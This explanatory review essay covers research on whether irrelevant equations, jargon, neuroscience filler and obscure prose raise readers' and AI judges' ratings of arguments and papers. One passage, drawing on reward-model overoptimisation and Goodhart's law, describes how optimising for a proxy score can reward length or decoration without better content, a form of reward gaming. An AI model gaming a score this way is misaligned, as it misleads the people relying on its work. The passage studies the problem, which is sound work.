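# How formalism, jargon and obscure writing raise the judged quality of arguments

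## What does it mean for presentation to inflate judged quality?

Readers' ratings of an argument, an explanation or a research paper depend on how it is written as well as on what it claims. Psychologists have studied this for nearly two decades by changing a text's presentation, but not its claims, and seeing whether the ratings change. Surprisingly, in some experiments ratings rose when the changes made the text harder to follow or check, for example by adding an equation, a string of technical terms or a tangled sentence. Dan Sperber's *The Guru Effect* (2010) is named for readers' habit of judging profound what they have failed to grasp.

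Judged quality is the rating that a reader, referee or language model gives a text. Presentation inflates judged quality when it raises the rating without improving the content.

Complaints about academic writing often treat formalism, jargon and obscurity as the same thing. Formalism is the use of equations or symbols, jargon is the specialist vocabulary of an expert group, and obscurity is difficulty in working out what a text claims, whatever the cause. A text can have any one of them without the others. A page of pure mathematics may be nearly all symbols and still be clear to its intended readers. Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics to social science, remarks in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) that a typical mathematical referee will not accept a sentence whose meaning is obscure. "Myocardial infarction" is jargon, but doctors understand it. A sentence can also be obscure even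 if all its words are common.

The political theorist Jon Elster makes a related distinction between the "soft" obscurantism that critics find in French theory and the "hard" obscurantism of much mathematical and statistical social science (*Hard and Soft Obscurantism in the Humanities and Social Sciences*, 2024). Elster (2016), in *Tool-box or toy-box?*, describes the hard variety as models and procedures that have become ends in themselves and no longer explain anything. A model can fit that description even if every symbol is defined and every step is valid, so formalism can lack explanatory value without being obscure.

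### One argument in four versions

Take a short moral argument: lying is wrong because it uses the listener as a tool.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | Lying uses the listener as a tool: the liar gets what he wants by controlling what the listener believes. It is wrong to use a person as a tool. So lying is wrong. |
| Needless formula | The plain text, followed by: In symbols, ∀x(Lx → Tx); ∀x(Tx → Wx); therefore ∀x(Lx → Wx), where L stands for lying, T for using a person as a tool and W for being wrong. |
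| Needless jargon | Mendacity instrumentalises the addressee: the mendacious agent secures his ends through doxastic control of his interlocutor. The instrumentalisation of persons is impermissible. Mendacity is therefore impermissible. |
| Obscure | Whoever is lied to is no longer there to be spoken to. The words go through him to an end that was never his, and what was a someone has become a by-which. This cannot be let stand, and the lie falls with it. |

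The symbols in the formula version repeat the plain sentences ("for anything at all, if it is a lie, it uses a person as a tool", and so on). They are irrelevant formalism, because without them the text would make the same claims with the same support. But if the author had written W = kT, meaning that the wrongness of a lie is proportional to how much it uses the listener, the text would contain a new claim without support, and a reader would have a reason to change the rating.

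The jargon version swaps ordinary words for learned ones ("doxastic" means "to do with belief") and seems to change nothing else. But suppose the author had used Kant's phrase and written that the liar treats the listener *merely* as a means. People constantly use one another as tools, as a passenger uses a taxi driver, and mostly do no wrong. "Merely" limits the objection to cases where the person is treated as nothing more than a tool, which fixes a flaw in the plain version. A philosopher who preferred this wording would be responding to a better argument, even though an outsider might see only fancier language.

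It is hard to tell whether the obscure version makes the same argument or a different one, such as that a lie destroys conversation. A reader who admires it may have supplied the second argument themselves. This is a problem for experimenters, because the more obscure they make a text, the less sure they can be that they have kept its claims the same.

A fair test has to hold fixed the claims, the reasons for them, the topic, the supposed author and the length. Adding the formula makes the plain text more than 50% longer. Length matters by itself, since *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that people were more satisfied by longer explanations and by explanations containing neuroscience, and that each factor contributed independently. An experimenter who adds a sentence of jargon and compares the result with the shorter original cannot tell whether the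 jargon or the extra length caused any difference in ratings.

One remedy is to test both adding jargon and substituting it for ordinary words. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo started from an empty explanation of why some candy gives off sparks ("Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light"). In one version, they added talk of colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves. In another, they replaced ordinary words with technical ones and kept the length the same. Both methods have drawbacks, since adding jargon lengthens the text and substituting it removes words the reader could have understood.

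### When is a higher rating a bias?

A rise in ratings counts as bias only if the change in presentation added no content. This is fairly easy to establish for the equation that Eriksson added to research abstracts, because he took it from an unrelated paper and nothing in the abstracts corresponded to its symbols. It is harder to establish for a dense page of philosophy. *Wittgenstein's Curse*, a Wilson Quarterly essay that is otherwise critical of academic prose, grants that difficult subjects can require difficult writing and new words, and asks why a philosopher should be easier to follow than a car mechanic. If judges prefer the harder of two philosophical papers, the reason may be that it contains more. Showing that the preference is a bias would require an easier version that specialists agree has the same content.

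A reader can also overrate a text without being foolish. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that someone who cannot understand a technical term may still infer from its presence that the phenomenon has an underlying cause, or that experts understand it. Treating the term as weak evidence that a good explanation exists is often sensible. But it is less reliable evidence that the text itself contains a good explanation, because anybody can insert a technical term.

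### How experimenters measure the effect

In a between-subject design, different people rate the different versions. Nobody sees the plain text next to the decorated one, so participants can't guess the experiment's purpose by comparing them. But some people rate more generously than others, and it takes many participants to average out these differences. In a within-subject design, each person rates both kinds of text and serves as their own baseline, which makes small effects easier to detect but gives participants a chance to spot the manipulation. In their earlier studies, Cruz and Lombrozo showed each participant explanations with and without jargon. In one later study, they showed each participant only one kind and dropped a question about jargon that might have drawn attention to it.

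Many studies also vary the quality of the content. *Idea Technology and Ideology*, a review article, describes an experiment in which Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins presented good and bad explanations with and without neuroscience. This design let them test whether the neuroscience raised the judged quality of bad explanations more than that of good ones. Experts also rated the explanations, which provided a check that the neuroscience was irrelevant.

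Rating scales differ from study to study, so a gain in raw points means little. In a well-known experiment irrelevant neuroscience added about one point on a seven-point scale, and Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* asked whether that was a lot or a little and concluded that it was impossible to say. The usual way round this is to divide the gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average:

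d = (average rating with the addition − average rating without it) / standard deviation

Suppose a formula raises ratings by 5 points on a 100-point scale and the ratings have a standard deviation of 20. Then the effect size d is 5/20 = 0.25. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average text with the formula is rated higher than about 60 per cent of the texts without it. By convention, researchers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

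Many within-subject studies divide the gain by the standard deviation of people's differences between their two ratings. If r is the correlation between a person's two ratings, and both kinds of text have the same spread of ratings, this standard deviation is the ordinary one multiplied by √(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.8, the 20 points become about 12.6, and the same 5-point gain gives an effect size of 0.40 instead of 0.25. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing them may think that one formula raised ratings more than the other.

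For whole papers, experimenters need a content-preserving rewrite, which changes the wording but keeps the claims and evidence. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude Opus 5, rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The model wrote a confident and a hesitant version of each paper, and another pair imitating native and non-native English. Its instructions listed what it could not change and required it to keep the length and structure. The researchers then compared each rewrite with its original. Scores for similarity in meaning and in technical vocabulary were close to the maximum of 1, and scores for factual consistency ranged from 0.895 to 0.982. The hesitant versions scored lowest on factual consistency, but their score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed the hedging and boosting expressions.

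It is debatable whether hedges are mere style, because "this may show" claims less than "this shows". Adding confidence can also change a claim, as in one of the team's own samples. The original passage describes papers that "also differ" in content, and the confident rewrite changes this to "invariably differ", which is strictly a stronger claim. The difference is only one adverb, but it shows how hard it is to alter confidence and nothing else.

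Language models give the same paper different scores on different occasions, so the study also had each model review ten papers ten times. On a ten-point scale, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.48 for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A half-point gap between two versions of a paper is therefore about as large as GPT-5.5's usual variation and much smaller than Gemini's. To test their method, the researchers told AI reviewers to put substantial weight on style and confirmed that the method detected this deliberate bias. Without such a check, a finding of no effect would be hard to interpret, because the method might have missed a real one.

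Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, make the logic explicit for research ideas. They treat an idea as a pair, substance S and style T, and look at the shift in the judge's score J when only the style changes:

Δ = J(S, T′) − J(S, T)

A judge who ignores style has a Δ near zero, but so does one who gives everything seven out of ten. To tell these judges apart, Ji and colleagues also wrote hollow, flawed and enriched versions of each idea, and counted how often a judge put the enriched version above the plain one and the plain one above the other two. They used a neutral paraphrase as a control because any rewording may slightly change a score. Their index of style bias averages the absolute gap between the scores of the styled version and the paraphrase, so random variation in a judge's scores also raises it, and it cannot show which style the judge prefers.

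### Philosophy without an answer key

A failed experiment may correct a physicist who was taken in by an impressive paper, and a mathematician can check the proof, but philosophy mostly lacks such corrections. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question "conceptual" if it has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method of settling it, but people can make progress on it by weighing arguments. One example is whether humans have free will. Cooper and colleagues rate arguments and leave the conclusions open, on the theory that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a given objection to it is strong.

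Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of philosophical and political positions, and their raters gave each one separate scores for strength, correctness, clarity and "dead weight" (the share of the text that does not criticise the position), among other things. Separate scores are useful here because a needless formula should raise the dead weight score without changing the strength score. Obscurity is a bigger problem, because a rater who cannot tell what a critique is saying cannot reliably score its strength or correctness. So when Cooper and colleagues grade an AI model against human raters, they ignore a rater's strength and correctness scores for any critique that the rater gave less than half marks for clarity.

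Differences of interpretation were also among the most common causes of large disagreement between raters. The raters resolved nearly all of their large disagreements on a test set of 52 critiques, but this took seven or eight hours of meetings, and journal referees rarely get that much time for discussion. Philosophy has no answer key, so it relies on the approval of referees and readers and, increasingly, of language models.

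An AI judge is a language model asked to score or rank texts. It usually gets a text and a list of criteria and returns a number, often with written reasons, but sometimes it gets two texts and picks the better one. People use AI judges because automated systems can now produce research ideas far faster than anyone can test them, and conference reviewers face more papers than they can read. Cooper and colleagues tried dozens of models on their critiques and measured how often each put a pair in the wrong order, giving mistakes more weight when the human scores were further apart. GPT-5, the best of the models they tried in 2025, had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Because the test measures agreement with an expert, a model that matched the expert perfectly would also reproduce any weakness the expert has for impressive prose.

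A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the thing one cares about. Scores from referees and AI judges, for example, are proxies for philosophical merit. Proxies work because they usually correlate with the real thing, but the reason for the correlation matters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, an automatic scorer may learn to reward length, and picking answers by that score will then yield longer ones that are no better. Formalism may be similar. If careful philosophers use symbols when a problem demands them, symbols will be a fair sign of care until writers start adding them to appear careful.

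That last step is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular wording, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats a list of four ways this can happen. A proxy may be imperfectly correlated with the goal, so that picking the top scorers also selects for errors in the proxy, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. Heavy optimisation may lead to unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. The proxy and the goal may share a cause, as length and quality do in the example above. Or somebody may manipulate the proxy deliberately. *On Goodhart's law* models the measure as the goal plus an error, and finds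 that the harm is weak when errors are normally distributed, but that if extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores can go with *lower* values of the goal.

The suspicion about philosophy therefore involves three claims, and settling one doesn't settle the next. The first is that readers rate a text higher when somebody adds formalism, jargon or obscurity that contributes no content. The second is that the people and AI models who judge philosophy do the same. The third is that optimising for their approval, by training a model on it or by picking the best-rated of many drafts, inflates the ratings further. Most of the experiments bear on the first claim, and they mostly used scientific abstracts, explanations and papers, so applying their results to philosophical arguments is an inference.

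## Do irrelevant equations make research look better?

The most direct test of whether an irrelevant equation raises judged quality is a small experiment that Eriksson ran on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. He advertised for users with a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports, and offered them 50 cents for about five minutes' work. He recruited 200 American adults with an average age of 32.

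Participants were told that conference organisers often have to pick the best research from short abstracts. They then judged two abstracts in the same way, rating the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. Both abstracts came from real papers in good journals. One was about whether the Meriam, who fish and hunt turtles in the Torres Strait, share food as insurance against bad days. The other was about a field experiment on how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white applicants.

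Eriksson had added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts. It introduced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects", with the model's equation in brackets. He had adapted it from a 1984 paper on reaction times, unrelated to either abstract. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the sentence in the food-sharing abstract and half in the job-seeking one, so a general preference for one topic should cancel out. Eriksson subtracted each participant's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the altered one.

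The altered abstract scored 4.7 points higher on average, but the gain depended heavily on what people had studied:

| Area of degree | People | Average gain | Standard deviation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | 19.2 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 16.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 21.2 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
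| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 23.3 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 21.0 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Each interval can be calculated from the other columns as the average gain plus or minus about two standard errors. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people.

Dividing the mean difference of 4.7 by the standard deviation of people's differences, 21.0, gives an effect size of about 0.22, which is small by the usual convention. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 59% of people would rate the abstract with the equation higher, compared with 50% if the added sentence had no effect. Because this effect size is based on the spread of people's differences, it isn't directly comparable with one from a between-subject study.

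### What did the sentence do?

Since Eriksson assigned the sentence at random, it very probably caused the higher ratings, but it is less clear which part of it did. The equation means nothing in its new setting, but the words around it amount to a claim that the researchers built a model. A commenter on Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames* pointed out that abstracts in some fields are teasers, and that readers normally assume the paper will contain the work its abstract describes. A reader who assumes this could reasonably think that fitting such a model to such unpromising material would be impressive. The commenter added that the sentence was odd enough to make a careful reader suspicious.

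Another commenter attributed the effect to the word "model". The altered abstract was also longer, and length alone can raise ratings. Eriksson could have separated these explanations by showing other participants the same sentence without the equation, or an equally irrelevant sentence without mathematics. He did neither, so his 4.7-point difference is the combined effect of the equation, the promise of a model and the added length.

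The differences between fields are hard to interpret because people can't be randomly assigned to degrees. Eriksson predicted before the experiment that the equation would impress people from the humanities and social sciences but not people from mathematics, science and technology, which makes the pattern more credible than if he had noticed it afterwards. He suggests that people without mathematical training can't evaluate the equation, but he says that he did not test this and that some other difference between the two groups might matter. The neuroscience study by Weisberg and colleagues, in which experts gave irrelevant neuroscience no extra credit, is consistent with his explanation but doesn't confirm it. General experience of reading research did not help, since the equation raised ratings at least as much among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who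 had read between 10 and 100.

Some of the groups are very small. The 31 people with "other" degrees are 16% of the sample but contribute nearly half of the total gain. Without them, the average gain falls to about 3 points, which is on the edge of what chance could produce. Dropping the group with the biggest effect is unfair to Eriksson, but it shows how much the average depends on a few people. His summary counts medicine among the fields without an effect, but a group of 16 people is too small to establish that. The gain for the whole sample is well within their interval.

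These participants are also poor stand-ins for academic referees. Only 12% of them (24 people) reported having a doctorate, and qualifications were self-reported in a task open only to people who claimed to have them. A referee also reads the whole paper and should notice that the promised model is missing. Because the study used only two abstracts and one equation, it can't show whether a longer derivation or a relevant-looking formula would have had a larger or smaller effect.

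The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, concluded from the paper only that irrelevant mathematics can *sometimes* impress readers who don't understand it. He thought it certainly didn't show that this always happens, or that it matters much for how the public receives science. That seems about right. No replication appears to have been published by October 2026, so the "nonsense math effect" seems to rest on one experiment, now fourteen years old.

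### Charts and chemical formulas

A similar claim about consumers has held up less well. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink's *Blinded with Science* (2014) reported three experiments in which "trivial" graphs and formulas made people believe more strongly that a drug worked. In the first, participants read that a new medication had cut the share of people catching a cold from 87% to 47%, and some also saw a bar chart of the two numbers. Of the 31 people who saw no chart, 10 said the drug did not really reduce illness, compared with 1 of the 29 who saw it. The second experiment used students, a smaller drug effect and a fairer comparison text that repeated the numbers. The third replaced the chart with the drug's chemical formula, and belief rose again.

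Tal and Wansink thought that the charts persuaded people because charts look scientific. Tal later made the same point to people who work on jury trials, in The Jury Expert's *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (2015). But a chart can also help readers see how big an effect is. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), Dragicevic and Jansen tested this alternative by repeating the chart experiments with an added test of understanding. After rating the drug, participants imagined 20 people who would otherwise catch a cold and estimated how many would still catch it if they took the medication. If the drug cuts the share of people who catch a cold from 87% to 47%, the right answer is 20 × 47/87, or about 11.

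Dragicevic and Jansen ran four experiments with 623 people in total, and none reproduced the persuasive effect. In the first, 90% of people who saw no chart believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 87% of those who saw one. Belief was already so high that a chart could hardly have raised it. The next three experiments used a nine-point scale, on which people without a chart averaged well below the maximum, and the chart still did not raise belief. In the fourth, which used Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk as Tal and Wansink's first experiment had, the chart lowered belief. They could not explain this, but one guess was that the bar labelled "Control" reminded people that the numbers came from a clinical trial, which might be small or badly run.

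The chart seemed to help understanding a little. In the first experiment, the typical error on the 20-person question was about a third smaller with the chart. The later experiments found a weaker effect or none, and pooling all four suggested a small gain in understanding and a probable loss in persuasion.

These experiments don't completely refute Tal and Wansink. People who saw no chart were much more convinced that the drug worked than those in the original study, and nobody knows why. Dragicevic and Jansen also left out the chemical formula because they were interested in charts, so the part of Tal and Wansink's study closest to Eriksson's has not been retested. The *Blinded with science* page in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only the Dragicevic and Jansen attempt and records it as failed.

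As their method shows, an experimenter testing whether formalism biases judgement has to rule out that it helped people understand. Eriksson's meaningless equation does this well, since an equation about reaction times can't help anyone understand food sharing. This would be much harder with a relevant equation, even one the text didn't need.

### Do equations win readers?

In biology, papers with more equations seem to attract less attention, the opposite of what one might expect if equations impressed scientists in general. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and each paper's citations up to May 2011. They excluded self-citations and equations printed within a line of text. The average paper had 0.43 equations per page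 and 45 citations.

Fawcett and Higginson's statistical model adjusts for the journal and the length of the paper. In the model, each extra equation per page in the main text multiplies a paper's expected citations by 0.72, a 28% reduction, so a little over two extra equations per page would halve them. The result held among the 247 papers with at least one equation, so it wasn't just a difference between mathematical papers and the rest.

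The loss of citations came from non-theoretical papers, which cited an article 35% less for each additional equation per page in its main text. Theoretical papers did not cite equation-heavy articles less, and they cited long articles more when those had many equations per page. Fawcett and Higginson classified the 28,068 citing papers as theoretical or non-theoretical by searching titles and abstracts for "model" and its variants, excluding phrases such as "model organism". They checked 200 papers by hand and found that this method had classified 84.5% correctly.

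The journal's readers objected in several letters. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, noted that the original analysis assumed equations had the same effect in every journal. When he let the effect vary, the model fitted substantially better, and equations went with more citations in The American Naturalist, the most theoretical of the three journals. The factor there was 2.1, though he gave no margin of error. He also suggested that most biologists may be less interested in theory, perhaps with good reason, since most theories are likely to be wrong. Papers with a lot of theory tend to have a lot of equations, so citation counts cannot separate a dislike of equations from a lack of interest in theory.

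Fawcett and Higginson's figures for appendices are too imprecise to separate the effect of equations from the effect of a paper being theoretical. A paper with its mathematics in an appendix is just as theoretical as one with it in the main text, and equations in an appendix had a factor of 0.99, which is almost no effect. But the 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.52, which includes the 0.72 they found for the main text, so the data can't rule out that appendix equations go with the same drop.

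Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, objected more generally that a correlation does not show what would happen if authors removed their equations. Their papers might become unintelligible even to experts and collect no more citations than before. He also doubted that citations measure understanding. The paper describing BLAST, a tool for comparing genetic sequences, had 32,000 citations, yet biologists routinely misread the statistic that the tool reports. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, accepted the correlation but blamed the readers. As an example, they described their own model of malaria immunity, which they had expressed entirely in analogies. They were never able to formalize it and judged it essentially useless for further research. They also thought that moving equations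 to appendices would lead authors to explain them less and reviewers to check them less.

In the title of their reply to Chitnis and Smith, Fernandes, Gibbons, and Kane, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) call for "more explanation, not fewer equations", a milder recommendation than their critics had attributed to them.

The argument then moved to physics, where readers can usually cope with the mathematics. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, plotted citations against equations for papers in Physical Review Letters and saw no relationship. They also pointed out that the two most cited papers in the biology sample were full of equations. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, answered that two unusual papers out of 649 prove nothing, and that Kollmer and colleagues had drawn graphs without doing a statistical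 test. When they ran their own kind of analysis on the physics data, they found 6% fewer citations for each extra equation per page. The comparable figure for biology was 22%. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), in *Reply to Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, maintained that such trends cannot reliably be attributed to mathematics. Higginson and Fawcett have the stronger case on whether there is a correlation in physics, since they did the test. Gibbons and Fernandes had left the causal question open, and this exchange does not settle it.

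None of this directly contradicts Eriksson. Most equations in a biology journal are presumably relevant, so the citation studies provide little evidence about irrelevant ones. Citing a paper is also different from rating it. A biologist who can't follow a model may think highly of it but have no use for it, in which case equations would both raise judged quality and lower citations.

Every paper in the sample had passed peer review at a leading journal. If equations had impressed the referees, some weaker papers with many equations would have got through and then gathered few citations, which would produce the pattern that Fawcett and Higginson found. If referees had instead judged papers with equations more harshly, the theoretical papers that were accepted should have been unusually good. Without the rejected papers, it's impossible to tell which happened. Still, the studies are evidence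 against the idea that adding equations is an easy way to gain scientific influence, at least among non-theorists.

### Mathiness

Critics of equations in economics and machine learning usually object to something subtler than a formula taken from an unrelated paper. The economist Paul Romer gave the name "mathiness" to writing that mixes words and symbols, as real mathematical theory does, but leaves "ample room for slippage between statements in natural language versus formal language". The mathematics may be correct and on topic, but the reader accepts a broad claim in words because of a theorem that supports only a narrower one.

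Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, applied Romer's term to their own field. One of their examples is a paper that introduces an optimiser, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which works very well in practice. The paper includes a theorem that the optimiser converges in the convex case, where the error to be minimised is shaped like a bowl. But the paper is about non-convex problems, where the error can have many valleys, and the theorem does not cover them. A hurried reader may still think the optimiser has been proved to work. Lipton and Steinhardt note that other researchers later showed the proof was wrong even for the convex case.

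Their other examples include the "no free lunch" theorem, which roughly says that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. Researchers often cite it to excuse methods without guarantees, although it does not formally rule out methods that have them. Steinhardt also cites one of his own papers, where a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" had limited relevance to the proposed algorithm but might have given readers a sense of theoretical depth.

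Only the last example is close to the irrelevant formalism that Eriksson tested. The paper would have lost little without the Doeblin chains. In the other two, the mathematics is at least on topic, but the prose misleads the reader by suggesting something the theorem doesn't state. This matters in any field that uses formal methods for substantive work, including philosophy, because a specialist who checks every line of a proof can still miss that the sentence introducing it claims something the proof doesn't show.

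Lipton and Steinhardt also state that more equations, even ones that are hard to decipher, tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth. If true, this would be Eriksson's effect among real referees with mathematical training, even though his results suggest that such people should be immune. But they offer it as an observation from inside the field. Because they picked examples that fit, their list can show that mathiness exists but not how common it is or whether it changes reviewers' scores.

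Researchers have since measured how useful the mathematics is to people who try to repeat the work. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) relates features of machine-learning papers to the time it takes to reproduce their results. More proofs went with faster reproduction, up to about one proof for every two pages, where the benefit levelled off. Equations had a more complicated relationship with speed. Papers with none were slow to reproduce, and having up to five per page was associated with a larger saving of time than proofs were. The paper recommends putting a few well-chosen equations in the main text and the full proofs in an appendix, which is close to what Fawcett and Higginson recommended to biologists.

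These figures are also correlations, and they concern whether mathematics helps readers implement a paper's method. It could help them even if reviewers also give it too much credit. To test the remark about reviewers, researchers would have to send referees the same machine-learning paper with and without its unnecessary theorem and compare the scores. This is easy to do with AI reviewers, but no one seems to have done it with human ones.

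## Do neuroscience language and technical jargon make explanations seem better?

Researchers have tested irrelevant words far more often than irrelevant equations. Most of the experiments on words concern the seductive allure effect, in which people rate an explanation of human behaviour higher when it includes neuroscience that does nothing to explain the behaviour. Researchers have tried to replicate this effect dozens of times, whereas Eriksson's finding about equations rests on one experiment. The main effect has held up, though it is smaller than it first appeared. A famous claim about brain pictures has not held up.

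### The original experiment

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) described 18 psychological findings and gave four explanations of each. One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge". Researchers gave participants a list of facts that about half of people know, and asked which ones they knew and what share of other people would know them. People who knew a fact overestimated how many others did. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know it, when only 50% do.

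The good explanation of this finding was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves, which just repeats the finding. The other two versions added to each explanation the claim that brain scans trace the curse of knowledge to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. Neither explanation would lose anything without this claim, because it gives a rough location in the brain but no reason why knowing a fact would distort a guess about what other people know.

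Novices (81), students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience (22) and neuroscience experts (48) rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. The novices and students rated the bad explanations higher when they contained neuroscience. The experts did not, and they rated the good explanations lower when those contained neuroscience.

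The neuroscience appealed more to the students than to the novices, even though the students were learning the subject. With only 22 students, this difference could be chance, but it fits the idea, also raised in later studies, that a little training teaches people to value talk about the brain before it teaches them to judge it.

### Is it the length, the wording or the brain?

The neuroscience versions were longer and differed in grammar. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, pointed out that the plain bad explanation had the form "this happens because people make more mistakes about others". The repetition came right after "because", which made the circularity easy to spot. In the neuroscience version, a remark about the frontal lobe came after "because", and the repetition followed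 in a separate sentence. Readers might have missed the circularity for that reason alone. If so, a remark about anything else would have hidden it just as well.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues therefore left the argument intact and put the irrelevant sentence after it. In four experiments with 385 students, they compared neuroscience filler with no filler, social science filler, and filler from "hard" sciences such as genetics, physics and biochemistry. The table gives the gains in points on a seven-point scale.

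| Experiment | Students | Neuroscience over no filler | Neuroscience over social science | Neuroscience over hard science | Good explanation over circular one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 0.88 | – | – | 0.70 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.48 | 0.31 | – | 0.80 |
| 3 | 96 | – | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 108 | – | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, adding one irrelevant sentence about the brain raised ratings more than replacing a circular explanation with a real one. The neuroscience also raised ratings of good explanations about as much as ratings of circular ones, which it had not done in 2008.

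The second experiment partly tested the effect of length. For a finding about how people rotate objects in their minds, the social science filler was a remark that industrialisation affects how people perceive complex objects. It was about as long as the neuroscience sentence but raised ratings by only 0.18 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins cautioned that a remark about industrialisation may look so out of place that it lowers the rating, cancelling any benefit from the extra length.

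*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* varied neuroscience content and length separately, by trimming the neuroscience explanations to the length of the plain ones and padding the plain ones with empty psychological wording to the length of the neuroscience ones. The method section gives a sample of 381 people, but the abstract gives 322. Explanations with neuroscience had an average rating of 0.34, against 0.11 for those without it. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, so irrelevant neuroscience and padding raised ratings by about the same amount. Real explanations averaged 0.58 and circular ones −0.13, a difference about three times as large as either of the others.

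The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the gain from neuroscience was only about d = 0.13. Each participant in this study saw either neuroscience throughout or none at all, while Fernandez-Duque and colleagues showed participants both kinds of explanation, so they could compare them. That may explain part of the difference in results.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins also let people compare explanations directly. They showed 260 people a good and a bad explanation of the same finding and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. People chose the good explanation 63.5% of the time when neither contained neuroscience and 72.0% of the time when both did. When only the bad one did, they chose the good one 51.7% of the time, still above the 33% expected from random choice among three answers. Undergraduates accounted for most of the fall. Mechanical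 Turk workers chose the good explanation about as often when only the bad one contained neuroscience as when neither did.

The participants also wrote down their reasons. Where neuroscience was present, 58% of the reasons mentioned it, and 84% of those treated it as a merit. One person wrote that brain scans "seem more accurate". Undergraduates gave such reasons about twice as often as the Mechanical Turk workers, one of whom dismissed the "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes". The comments show that many people counted the mention of the brain in the bad explanation's favour, rather than simply overlooking its flaw.

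### Why the brain?

Prestige doesn't seem to explain why neuroscience impresses people. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues asked their students to rate nine disciplines for rigour, prestige and the gap between experts and lay people. Neuroscience came first, with biology, chemistry and genetics not far behind and the social sciences well below. If prestige caused the effect, filler from the hard sciences should have worked nearly as well as neuroscience. But explanations with hard science filler were rated only 0.20 points higher than those with social science filler in the third experiment, and slightly lower in the fourth.

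One of the hard science fillers was a formula for how long it takes to reach a target, added to an explanation of how babies do arithmetic. It resembles Eriksson's irrelevant equation, but it was one of 18 fillers, so the averages don't isolate its effect.

To check whether the neuroscience sentences were simply better sentences, the researchers showed the filler sentences by themselves to 39 other students and asked whether each one could appear in a textbook or academic publication. Hard science sentences scored 5.03 out of 7, neuroscience 4.57 and social science 4.36. This is weak evidence because each group had only 12 to 14 people, but it gives no sign that the neuroscience sentences were better.

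Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concluded that people think of the brain as the engine of the mind, and so treat any statement about the brain as relevant to a question about the mind. Two things count against a simple version of this account. People who believe that the mind is separate from the body should be less impressed by neuroscience, but belief in dualism did not predict how strongly the neuroscience influenced a student. Readers who think the brain causes behaviour are also right, and their mistake is to suppose that the particular sentence they are reading explains how. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues note that relevance can reasonably count as part of an argument's quality.

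A broader theory is that people like reductive explanations, which describe a thing in terms of its smaller parts or a more fundamental science. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, added irrelevant reductive information to explanations of findings from several natural and social sciences. Ratings rose across the disciplines, so the effect is not limited to psychology and the brain. For example, an irrelevant remark about chemistry can raise the ratings of a biology explanation.

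This can be reconciled with the weak results for genetics and physics in the experiments above. Both are more fundamental than psychology, but they are further from it than neuroscience, which is the next level down. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that hard science may be too remote from a mental phenomenon to seem to explain it. If so, irrelevant scientific information improves an explanation's ratings most when it comes from one level below the topic and seems relevant.

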